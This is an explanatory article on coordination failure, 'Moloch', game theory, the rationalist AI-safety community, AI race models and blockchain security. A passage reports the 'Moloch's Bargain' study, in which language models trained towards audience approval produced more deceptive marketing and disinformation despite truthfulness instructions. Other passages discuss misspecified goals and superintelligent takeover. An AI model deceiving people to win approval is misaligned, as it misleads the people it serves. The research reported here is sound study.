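# Moloch and coordination failure in crypto and AI safety writing

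## Coordination failure, collusion and the two communities that write about them

A coordination failure is an outcome that no one involved can escape by acting alone, even though everyone would prefer another available outcome. A common example is fishing fleets that empty the sea they all depend on. Since the mid-2010s, two groups of writers have used the idea to explain much of what goes wrong in the world: bloggers and researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence, and designers of blockchains, the shared databases on which cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Ethereum run. Many in both groups call the forces behind such failures "Moloch", after *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), in which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Blockchain designers also came to worry about the opposite problem, collusion, in which some people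 coordinate very well and harm everyone else.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The basic model is a two-player game. In the philosopher Steven Kuhn's version, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each of them the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. *Non-Cooperative Games*, by the economist Eric van Damme (2014), assigns numerical payoffs to a game with this structure. Higher numbers are better, and Tanya's payoff comes first in each pair.

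| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Tanya confesses** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque stays silent, Tanya gets 3 for silence and 4 for confessing. If he confesses, she gets 0 for silence and 1 for confessing. She should therefore confess whatever he does. Cinque can reason in the same way, and the two end up with 1 each, though both would have got 3 by staying silent. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting", and use those words in any game with the same ranking of results: a lone defector does best, followed by each of two cooperators, each of two defectors, and a lone cooperator.

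The outcome in which both confess is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing only their own choice. John Nash introduced the concept in his 1950 doctoral thesis. If Tanya switched to silence, her payoff would drop from 1 to 0. An equilibrium can be stable and still be bad for everyone in it. Kuhn notes that the argument only requires each prisoner to know their own payoffs. Talking beforehand would not change the result, since each would still gain by breaking an agreement to stay silent. A binding contract would change it, and van Damme thinks the players would no doubt sign one.

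Repeating the game can help players cooperate without a contract. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950, and the players did not settle into steady defection. Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that cooperation can be an equilibrium when a game has no fixed last round. In that equilibrium, each player cooperates until the other defects, and always defects from then on. Using van Damme's payoffs, let p be the chance that another round follows. Cooperating throughout has an expected payoff of 3/(1 − p). Defecting now yields 4 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected payoff of 4 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation does at least as well whenever p is one third or more. This is one reason why neighbours and trading partners often keep agreements without a court to enforce them,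 and why companies can sustain price-fixing agreements.

The stag hunt is a milder relative of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players can choose a safe option worth, say, 3 whatever the other does, or a risky option worth 4 if both choose it and nothing to a player who chooses it alone. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to choose the safe option, and also for both to choose the risky one. Two players stuck on the safe option need only good reason to believe that the other will switch. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, believing that the other player will cooperate makes no difference, because defecting against a cooperator gives the highest payoff.

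The philosopher Garrett Cullity draws a related distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. For him, a *collective action* problem comes from conflicting interests, while a *coordination* problem comes from missing information, as when two friends agree to meet at "the cathedral" and go to different ones. Writers on Moloch and on blockchains tend to use "coordination" for both kinds of problem. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, for example, defines coordination in *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020) as the ability of large groups to work together for their common interest. The distinction matters because a remedy for missing information will do little about a conflict of interest.

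### Free riders and races to the bottom

The dilemma also arises in larger groups whenever people have to pay for something they will all enjoy. Economists call such things public goods because it is hard to keep non-payers from using them and one person's use leaves as much for others. Street lighting and national defence are textbook examples, and blockchain developers add the open-source software they all rely on.

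Suppose ten neighbours each have 10 dollars and can pay into a common fund, which turns every dollar into three dollars' worth of benefit shared equally among all ten. If everyone pays in all their money, each ends up with 30 dollars. If nine pay and one doesn't, the nine end up with 27 dollars each and the tenth with 37. If only one pays, that person ends up with 3. Each dollar paid in returns only thirty cents to the person who paid it, whatever the others do, so each neighbour has a reason to hold back. If they all do, the fund stays empty and everyone is left with 10 dollars.

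The neighbour who ends up with 37 dollars is a free rider. The economist Mancur Olson wrote the first book-length study of the problem, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). As Cullity summarises it, Olson held that free riding gets worse as groups grow, and that in a democracy tightly knit minorities tend to prevail over a large, loosely connected majority. One of his remedies was to give contributors a private benefit, as a union does when it offers its members cheaper insurance. Thomas Hobbes had earlier proposed a state strong enough to punish people who do not do their part. Cullity points out that punishment only replaces one free-rider problem with a more tolerable one, because the group must now pay for the policing. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later studied communities that had managed shared natural resources without state regulation or private ownership, so neither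 is strictly necessary.

A race to the bottom follows the same logic in steps. Suppose several ferry companies spend the same share of revenue on safety inspections. One cuts its inspections, lowers its fares and takes passengers from the rest. The others match the cut to win them back. Market shares return to roughly where they began, but every boat now gets fewer inspections, and the next cut starts from that lower level. This can happen even if no owner wants unsafe ferries. Alexander calls this a multipolar trap, a competition among many actors in which whoever sacrifices some shared value gains an edge, so all end up sacrificing it.

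But passengers did get cheaper tickets. If competition had cut only the companies' profit margins, passengers would have called it a working market, even though the owners could still have called it a race to the bottom.

### Collusion and cartels

Van Damme's table fits that second case exactly. In this example, two sellers each choose between a high price, which means cooperating with each other, and a low price, which means defecting. The example then adds their customers, with figures again chosen for illustration.

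| Prices | Seller A | Seller B | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| A high, B low | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| A low, B high | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Both low | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

The sellers still face a prisoner's dilemma, and both still prefer the first row to the last. But with customers included, the total is highest when the sellers fail to cooperate and lowest when they succeed.

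Collusion is coordination within a group that harms people outside it. Buterin also calls it partial coordination, or "a group defecting against a broader group". He uses "collusion" more broadly than most people do. His examples include price-fixing, bribery, citizens who sacrifice themselves for an aggressor state in a war, and blackmail, even though one party to it is unwilling. A cartel is a lasting collusion among competitors, for example to keep prices high or exclude others.

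Each member of a cartel could earn 4 instead of 3 by quietly undercutting the rest, so the cartel lasts only if its members expect to keep dealing with one another or can punish a cheat. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a cartel exists at all. Buterin imagines three sellers who would each charge between 5 and 10 dollars if they acted independently, depending on their costs, and between 8 and 13 if they colluded. A customer who sees a price of 8.75 cannot tell whether the sellers are colluding. A law against charging more than 8 dollars would punish honest sellers in years when costs are high, so Buterin concludes that the law should forbid the agreement rather than cap the price. Enforcing such a law requires proving the agreement, which is hard.

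### Players who choose alone and players who form coalitions

Whether the two sellers can exploit their customers depends on whether they can make a binding deal. Game theory treats the two cases in separate branches, called "non-cooperative" and "cooperative". Van Damme warns that these names are misleading. Players are equally selfish in both branches. In non-cooperative theory, players choose individually, and a promise is binding only if the rules of the game make it so. In cooperative theory, players may negotiate, form coalitions and pay one another for support, and the model assumes that something outside the game enforces their agreements at no cost.

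John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in 1944, thought that choosing allies was the crucial part of any game with more than two players. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, instead based his theory on "the absence of coalitions". This let him prove that every game with a finite number of players and moves has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided players may choose their moves at random. There is no such guarantee when players can form coalitions, because in some games every division of the reward leaves some group that could do better by breaking away.

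The two sellers both charge the low price if they play Nash's kind of game once, but in the coalitional kind they sign a contract, both charge the high price, and the customers lose 6. A claim that a set of rules protects the public therefore depends on which kind of game people are playing.

### The rationalists and AI safety writers

The first community grew up around LessWrong, a web forum for essays on reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, founded it in 2009, and its members often call themselves rationalists. Alexander wrote there before starting his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which operated from 2005 to 2024. It worked on existential risks, threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

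These writers had practical reasons to study incentives. Anyone who builds an AI system has to specify a goal for it, and a system smarter than its designers may satisfy the wording of the goal while defeating its purpose. In a standard example that Buterin gives, a machine told to cure cancer might find that the surest method is to kill everyone. They also asked how a program should play the prisoner's dilemma against another program whose code it can read, a situation that software might face but people seldom do. The Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work on AI safety, has a reference entry titled *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Competition between AI developers was another reason, because it could turn into a race to the bottom on safety.

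### The Ethereum designers

Buterin was nineteen when he published the design of Ethereum in late 2013, and the network began running in July 2015. His essay collection *Proof of Stake* (2022), edited by the media scholar Nathan Schneider, includes a glossary of the field, and a few of its terms are needed here. A blockchain is a database that many computers share, made of a chain of blocks of data. The computers can add blocks but cannot delete them. Since no company runs the database, the computers need a rule for deciding which of them adds the next block. Under proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, computers called miners compete at calculations that take a lot of computing power, and the winner collects newly issued currency. Under proof of stake, computers called validators lock up some of their own currency, earn a reward for honest work and can lose the deposit if they cheat. Ethereum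 started with proof of work and switched in 2022.

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, so nobody can quietly alter what it does. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that uses smart contracts to control its shared funds and enforce its voting rules. Dissatisfied users can fork a blockchain by copying it, changing the rules and continuing with their own version. Designers worry most about the 51% attack, in which miners who control most of the computing power rewrite recent transaction history, for instance to take back money they have already spent.

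Mechanism design is the economists' term for writing the rules of a game so that selfish players produce a desired result. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for its theory. Blockchain designers combine it with cryptography and call the combination cryptoeconomics. They need it because a blockchain's participants are strangers, often anonymous, with no manager or court over them, so if cheating is profitable, somebody will cheat.

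The distinction between individual choice and coalitions matters for the security of proof of work. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) wrote that proof of work is provably secure if attackers hold less than 25% of the mining power and everyone else is rational and does not collude. Ruling out collusion makes this a noncooperative game, the kind Nash studied. Buterin added that an attack costs nothing to an attacker large enough to succeed. Miners who might form a coalition are like the two sellers who could sign a contract, and the currency's users are like the sellers' customers.

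The two communities were reading each other early on. A LessWrong user, posting about one of Buterin's thought experiments, *The P + epsilon Attack*, remarked that Buterin was "really on a roll" and had taken up an idea the forum often discussed, games between agents who can read each other's source code. In *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, Buterin (2016) thanked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had proposed using blockchains to solve global coordination problems, for comments on a draft. The essay, reprinted in *Proof of Stake*, also cites a short story by Alexander. Buterin argued that both fields were trying to control a very clever system with a simple and rigid one. In AI safety, agents with an IQ of 150 try to control agents with an IQ of 6,000; in cryptoeconomics, agents with an IQ of 5 try to control agents with an IQ of 150. The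 acknowledgement and the citation are firm evidence of contact, but they do not show whether either group got its view of coordination from the other.

The two groups started from different coordination problems. AI safety writers mostly looked at people who would all gain by cooperating but failed to do so. Blockchain designers hoped that miners would fail to cooperate, even though the miners would gain by it. Buterin later allowed for both cases, and for a third in which the victims of a collusion have to coordinate to undo it. Anyone who offers to help people work together therefore has to work out when more coordination is better, and for whom, a question that doesn't come up in the two-person prisoner's dilemma.

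## Rationalist essays on multipolar traps and AI races, 2013–2019

Alexander posted *Meditations on Moloch* on 30 July 2014. One version opens with his reading for that month: Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence*, Allen Ginsberg's poem about Moloch, and essays by Nick Land, a philosopher who holds that societies decline when they shield people from the harsher laws of nature. Alexander thought all three writers were trying to describe the same thing. Ginsberg asks what ate up the minds of his generation and answers "Moloch", the god to whom worshippers in the old stories sacrificed their children. Alexander asked who keeps the present system going if everyone hates it. He did not believe Moloch was real, but he wrote that picturing the system as a person shows how little it behaves like one.

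His first example, built on a passing remark of Bostrom's, is a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against the rules or fails to enforce them. Every citizen, including the leaders, hates this, but they obey because they expect the others to enforce the rules.

Around the end of 2015, the blogger Artir answered the essay point by point in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, published on Nintil. In the shock country, he wrote, somebody could say over a family dinner that the system is nonsense. The relatives would agree, none of them would want to kill a cousin, and the idea would spread between households until the rules lapsed. That is a fair answer if none of the relatives is an informer. The shock country resembles a stag hunt. People there obey only while they believe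 that others will punish them, so a change of belief is enough to free them. Talk helps much less in Alexander's central example, where everyone understands the situation perfectly and it still gets worse.

### The fish farms

A thousand companies each own a fish farm on the same lake. In clean water a farm earns 1,000 dollars a month. Each farm produces waste, which lowers the earnings of every farm on the lake by 1 dollar a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs 300 dollars a month. If everyone runs a filter, each farm earns 700.

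Alexander then has an owner called Steve switch his filter off. Steve saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste, and earns $999. Everyone else drops to $699. They notice that he is earning more and begin to switch their filters off too.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

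If k of the thousand farms on the lake run no filter, a farm without one earns 1,000 − k dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − k. An owner who switches off his filter therefore gains 299 dollars whatever the others do, and costs each of the other 999 owners a dollar. Once four hundred have switched off, Steve, who is one of them, earns 600 dollars, less than the 700 he earned when everyone ran a filter, so he proposes a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who leaves his filter off and earns 999 dollars, and other owners start switching off again. Each owner has some reason to want a pact, but a stronger reason to stay out of it while the others sign. Alexander called this the core of his objection to libertarianism.

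His figures do allow a partial pact. If 301 owners bind themselves to run filters and the other 699 do nothing, each member earns 1 dollar instead of zero, while each outsider earns 301. A minority can therefore start cleaning the lake without losing money, but every member would much rather be an outsider.

Nintil has a neater solution. The owners draw up a contract that, like a Kickstarter campaign, takes effect only if all thousand sign it, and a court fines anyone who signs and then switches off their filter. One refusal voids the contract and leaves everyone at zero, so an owner can no longer earn 999 dollars by refusing and signs to get 700. Artir recognized that requiring unanimity gives every owner a veto. A stubborn owner could hold out until each of the others paid him P dollars, which would leave him with 700 + 999P and each of them with 700 − P. The total is still 700,000 dollars,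 so Artir treated this as a dispute over rights in the lake, for the courts to settle. A contract that needed only 900 signatures would weaken the holdout, but owners would then earn more by being among the hundred who never signed.

Alexander and Artir both rely on enforcement here, but they disagree about who should do it. Alexander reduces government to agreements plus a way to enforce them, and he adds that guilds, schools, friendships and religions can supply both. Artir wants "governance", meaning specific rules applied by a trusted third party, and he doubts that it has to come from a state.

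Artir's other objection concerns motives. He thinks Alexander's traps mostly disappear if people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. In the lake example, this depends on the numbers. Suppose 95% selfish means that an owner minds a dollar lost by someone else as much as five cents of his own. Switching off his filter gains him 299 dollars and causes losses to others that he counts as about 50 dollars, so he switches it off. He would need to value other people's dollars at about thirty cents each to leave it on. If the same waste hurt ten thousand farms, three cents would be enough. A little altruism therefore does more to prevent the trap when the harm to others is very large compared with the cost of avoiding it.

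But Artir did not define his 5% that precisely, and much of his case concerns the norms of slightly unselfish people, who keep promises, shame cheats and trust their friends. He cites a 2013 experiment in which the economists Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange had prison inmates play the prisoner's dilemma, and many of them cooperated. The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards raised a similar doubt about Alexander's essay, asking whether he had ignored the work of Joe Henrich, who studies how culture shapes cooperation, and of the economist Robert Frank.

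Elinor Ostrom's research on shared natural resources is the most useful evidence on this point. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule of 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the common alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half the money. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have a clear membership, rules that the users could help change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. So people who share a lake can keep it clean. But her villagers had enforcement too, and they decided who was allowed in. Chris Waterguy, a reader commenting on Nintil, made this objection about Port Lameron Harbour, where local fishers claimed exclusive rights to the fishery and "actively defend it against outsiders", which he called coercion. Ostrom's success stories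 also tend to involve stable groups who expected to deal with each other for generations, and Alexander was most worried about competitors who do not.

### The general form of the trap

Alexander believes that all his examples follow the same pattern as the ferry companies, whose cuts made every boat less safe without putting any company ahead. He adds that when competition is fierce enough, anyone who refuses to make such a sacrifice dies out.

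Alexander's purest case is an island of rats. The first arrivals have plenty of food and spend their time making art. Their descendants fill the island until food runs short. A sect that gives up art to spend more time scrounging loses slightly fewer of its young each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. A sect that limits its births out of public spirit disappears. Alexander presents ten of his fourteen examples as being of this kind, among them sweatshops, arms races and cancer. In the other four (education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress), something such as social stigma limits the competition, but obvious waste continues because nobody gains by ending it alone. A scientist who adopts stricter statistics by herself, for example, just gets fewer exciting results.

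Several of Alexander's fourteen examples don't fit the pattern. On the blog Nintil, Artir points out that nobody is wearing away a shared value step by step in a one-off prisoner's dilemma or in a dollar auction, a game whose bidding rules can lead people to pay ten dollars for a one-dollar bill. Artir thinks someone could end the auction trap just by explaining it to the players. Corporate welfare doesn't fit because corporations and their employees want the subsidies, so it is a conflict of interest, and anyone who campaigns against it will have opponents. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum drew from Alexander's essay the lesson that "so much of what's wrong with the world is the fault of no one". This is true of the lake, but the people who lobby for subsidies bear some of the blame for them.

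Artir offered some evidence on whether real competition follows this pattern. The studies he cites found no race to the bottom between countries in pollution control or environmental certification, and some sign of one in employment protection. He wrote that if governments raced to cut taxes and rules, as the simple story predicts, the whole world would look like a giant Hong Kong. He also observed that countries in an arms race can inspect one another, and that nuclear stockpiles had shrunk since the Cold War. World military spending has risen again since he wrote, so his arms-race example looks weaker now.

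The best-known reply from inside the rationalist community was Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), which opened a series of posts on how large organisations go bad. It summarises Alexander's scenarios and asks why the world isn't in much worse shape. Mowshowitz traced readers' despair at Alexander's essay to an instinct that any sacrifice that brings an advantage must be made, because somebody else will make it. He argued that people who feel this way are picturing something close to perfect competition, in which rivals are so numerous and so alike that none can give up any profit and survive. Actual competitors usually have some slack, so kingdoms do not reliably expand until they break and sellers do not keep adding poison to coffee.

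This corrects the essay's tone more than its logic. Alexander agreed that the world is better than a pure multipolar trap would make it, and he explained why in a long section.

Artir also pointed to companies that had stopped competing. Makers of cathode ray tubes, the glass tubes in old television sets, faced falling demand and formed a cartel to reduce production in an orderly way. He counted this as a victory over Moloch. The manufacturers did benefit, but their customers were in the same position as those of the two colluding sellers. Artir answered that new firms can enter an open market if a cartel charges too much.

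### Four restraints, and how technology could weaken them

Alexander credits the present state of the world to four things. He calls three of them "bad" reasons because nobody chose them or can count on them.

The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the seabed, the first animals to reach it live well until others arrive and multiply. He thinks humans are at a similar stage, with wealth far outpacing population, and borrows economist Robin Hanson's name for it, the "dream time". People can spend time on art and philosophy because competition is not yet tight enough to penalize them for it.

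Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave owner who starves his workers gets less work out of them, so the cruelest treatment is not the most profitable. A sect trying to outbreed its neighbours is limited by the nine months each pregnancy takes. Technology could remove both limits. Drugs and tracking devices would let the slave owner push his workers harder, and minds that run as software could copy themselves as fast as anyone could build computers, which would also use up the spare resources. Artir replied that rules could constrain such minds just as they constrain people, but he did not say who would enforce them.

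Alexander calls his third restraint "utility maximization". Companies win partly by pleasing customers, and politicians partly by pleasing voters, so competition often pushes towards what people want. However fierce its rivals, a coffee plantation in Ethiopia cannot let its coffee become undrinkable, or Americans will stop buying it, and it cannot make the work unbearable, or the workers will leave. Alexander regards this restraint as one of civilisation's great achievements, but a fragile one. If the growers find a pesticide that raises yields and slowly poisons the drinkers, they will use it for as long as the drinkers don't know. If somebody invents a coffee-picking robot, the workers' wishes no longer matter to the plantation. Artir expected lawsuits, laboratories and "fair employment" labels to deal with much of this, at least in rich countries with working courts.

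In October 2025, Batu El and James Zou tested something close to the pesticide case in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose abstract the linguists' blog Language Log reproduced in a post of the same name. They had language models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained the models towards whatever the audiences preferred. In the headline results, a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. These increases occurred even though they had instructed the models to be truthful.

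That is good evidence for the weak point in Alexander's third restraint, since quite mild pressure was enough to separate what pleased an audience from what served it. It is much weaker evidence for the trap as a whole. The audiences were simulated too, so no customer ever used a bad product, and there were no courts or newspapers. The experiment also did not establish that an honest seller would go out of business, which would depend on whether a rival's 6% edge in sales is enough to cause that. Rivalry may not even be necessary, since a monopolist who trained a model on audience approval might well have got the same lies.

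Coordination was the restraint Alexander liked, and he accepted that the internet helps people find each other and organise. But he thought coordination worked only if the people coordinating had more than half of the available force on their side and nobody had invented a way to make it impossible. He feared that some people were working on such an invention. In an earlier post he had complained about "crypto-equity", company shares that trade on a blockchain. He understood the wish to escape from foolish governments, but he predicted that after enough disasters with biological or nuclear weapons, civilisation would regret having created untraceable and unstoppable ways to sell things. Artir, who thought Moloch overrated, agreed that this danger was real. Buterin had published his design for Ethereum about eight months before Alexander's essay, and some of Ethereum's developers later adopted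 the essay as an inspiration, although it criticised their line of work.

A superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any person, would break the other condition because it alone would hold more than half of the force. Alexander therefore saw two likely outcomes. In Yudkowsky's nightmare, a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal turns everything into, say, paper clips. In the other, which Hanson has described without finding it a nightmare, software copies of human minds compete and edit themselves until they have discarded art, love and perhaps consciousness. Artir conceded that he had no solution to either. He complained that Alexander had presented a long list of small problems, many of which people have solved, before two enormous unsolved ones, and that readers thought they were all the same problem.

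### The Gardener

Alexander writes that "the opposite of a trap is a garden," meaning a place where one authority decides what grows. He argues from six premises for a garden the size of the universe.

1. Competitors with no authority over them tend to sacrifice every value that they can exchange for an advantage.
2. Advancing technology will remove the restraints that now slow this down.
3. A country that suppresses competition inside its borders still faces competition from outside.
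4. Only an authority with no rivals anywhere can therefore end the process.
5. Machines more intelligent than people could design better machines in turn, so quickly that the first to start might outrun everyone else and suppress all rivals for good.
6. People could build that machine so that it shares human values.

He concludes that they should try, and so install "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". Near the end he names the Gardener Elua, after a god in a series of fantasy novels.

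The fourth premise describes what Bostrom calls a singleton: a single decision-making authority at the highest level, able to solve global coordination problems. The term is neutral and covers a democratic world government, a global dictatorship, or an all-powerful machine with any goals. A singleton ends multipolar traps by definition, because only one pole remains, but that authority may not be kind. Alexander knew this and described politics as a trade-off between tyranny, where "you risk Stalin", and discoordination, where you get every possible multipolar trap.

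Alexander reached the third premise by arguing with some neoreactionary writers, who want to replace democracy with strong hierarchical rule. They had proposed a walled garden, a conservative state that would keep harmful competition out. Alexander admired their diagnosis but thought the wall would fail. Foreign diseases, ideas, armies and businesses would put pressure on it, and the garden could fall, join the competition, or spend more and more on the wall. He had viewed monarchs more favorably, reasoning that a king has already won every contest and so has no incentives to distort his judgment. Readers objected that a king has to keep his generals and officials happy or lose his throne, and Artir added that he also has to worry about other kings. A superintelligence would have neither problem, which explains why Alexander chooses a machine.

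Each step after the third can fail. Even if many traps need an enforcer, they may not all need the same one. Writing on Nintil, Artir argues for a world of many overlapping institutions, each looking after the lake, street or stretch of air that its members share, helped by some altruism. He admits that this would be difficult, but thinks it easier than Alexander's plan, which requires people both to build a superintelligence and to make it nice. His scheme can tolerate one lake staying dirty, because the harm is local, but it copes badly with a danger that a single defector could impose on everyone, such as a laboratory releasing an engineered plague.

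The fifth premise is about how fast machines improve, which Yudkowsky and Hanson had already debated at book length. If machines improve gradually, several comparable ones could exist at once. Alexander says that in that case "we would be super-doomed", so by his own account the hopeful ending requires a sudden jump. The sixth premise is the unsolved technical problem that AI safety researchers work on.

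Many admirers of Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" accepted its account of coordination failure but not its proposed solution, a superintelligent "Gardener." Ethereum developers later founded MolochDAO, a shared fund that did not rely on superintelligence, and Buterin, who has acknowledged his debt to Alexander, has spent years looking for ways to coordinate without a Gardener.

### The race to build the first AI

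A laboratory would have to build a Gardener, and the essay barely discusses what happens when several laboratories want to be first. Nine months earlier, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had published a short technical report on that question. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which caution slows developers down.

Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team picks a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. The team with the highest c − s wins the race. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards the others. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards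 a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The larger the maximum µ, the more skill matters relative to recklessness. A team that abandons every precaution gains as much as the whole gap in skill between the weakest and strongest possible competitors when µ is 1, but only a small fraction of that gap when µ is large.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. That sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had and not how hard the problem was. In equilibrium all teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ. Against that, it adds a risk ε of disaster in the races that it would have won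 anyway, which costs ε/n. The two balance when

s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure comes to more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of its wins, for an expected payoff of 1/4. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time but would always succeed, for a payoff of 1/2. That outcome is unstable because a team that cuts its safety to 0.9 against a rival at full safety raises its chance of winning from 50% to 59.5%, and its payoff to about 0.54. The rival then has reason to cut as well. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others, until further cuts no longer raise its payoff. On the lake the ratchet runs to zero, but here it stops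 at 1/2 because a reckless winner also suffers the disaster.

Risk generally rises when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. Overtaking would be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The two are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, and it is low when the race is close.

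The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for some small cases.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Full public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low, but it is more dangerous when skill matters a great deal. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams increase it in most cases, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Extra teams then reduce the risk because only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to come first in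 a crowded field. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues sum up the general lesson as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." They suggest that teams could build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge, and that funders could favour research in which cutting corners brings little advantage. They also mention keeping capabilities secret, but concede that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

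The percentages depend on assumptions that could reasonably be changed, such as a fixed one-for-one trade-off between safety and speed, so they are not forecasts. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader suggested that teams would need some kinds of safety just to make their systems work in the real world, which would reduce the conflict between caution and speed. Another proposed adding a government regulator. Armstrong and colleagues had already listed possible refinements, such as different levels of enmity between different teams.

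The race paper resembles Alexander's essay but came first, so the likeness cannot be due to his influence. The documented link is Bostrom, who co-wrote the paper and whose book Alexander had just read when he wrote the essay. Later, in a post titled *Moloch*, someone at the institute urged LessWrong readers to read the essay and said the institute might do some research on the idea.

The race model also gives payoffs only to the teams, and this gap matters for its advice to merge and make agreements. It leaves out the people who would suffer in a disaster without having entered the race, and the people who would have to live with whatever a single merged team decided to do with its success.

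## Blockchains that depend on people failing to coordinate, 2014–2017

Armstrong and colleagues advised rival AI teams to trust one another, make agreements and perhaps merge. If a blockchain's miners followed the same advice, they would endanger its users, who are safe only while the miners do not act as one. Cryptocurrency researchers learned this mostly by studying attacks. By 2017 Buterin treated the difficulty of coordinating as a protection for users.

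### The 51% attack

A Bitcoin payment enters the record when a miner puts it in a block and other miners build more blocks on top. If two versions of the chain exist, everyone's software follows the one that took more computing work. An attacker can use this rule to spend the same money twice. He sends 100 bitcoins to an exchange, swaps them for dollars and withdraws the dollars. Meanwhile he secretly mines another version of the chain, in which he sent those bitcoins to himself. Once his version has taken more work, he publishes it, everyone's software switches to it, and the exchange has lost both the dollars and the bitcoins.

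An attacker's chance of overtaking the honest chain depends on his share of the computing power. Deribit Insights, a site run by a cryptocurrency exchange, describes ten miners who each hold a tenth of the power and never collude. An attacker among them has to outrun a chain that grows nine times as fast as his own. If he is six blocks behind, his chance of ever catching up is (1/9)⁶, or about one in 530,000. With 40% of the power, it is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. The Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell, in FXStreet's *Why Bitcoin hard fork is useless against attack 51* (2019), advises people who fear collusion to wait longer before they treat a payment as final. Waiting works well against a minority, but an attacker with more than half the power is certain to catch up eventually.

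Buterin noted that a successful attack costs the attacker nothing, because he also collects the mining rewards on his version of the chain, which is now the accepted one. Blocks on the losing version earn nothing, so other miners have a reason to join the winning one. A majority can also censor people by ignoring any block that contains their payments. It cannot spend their coins or issue extra ones to itself, because users' software rejects blocks that do either.

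Real mining was never much like ten strangers with a tenth of the computing power each. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards, and a pool's operator usually decides what goes into its blocks. In June 2014 a pool called GHash.io reached 51% of Bitcoin's computing power. One contribution to a LessWrong thread about it, *[tangential] Bitcoin*, compared this to holding more than half the votes in an election, which leaves nobody else a reason to vote.

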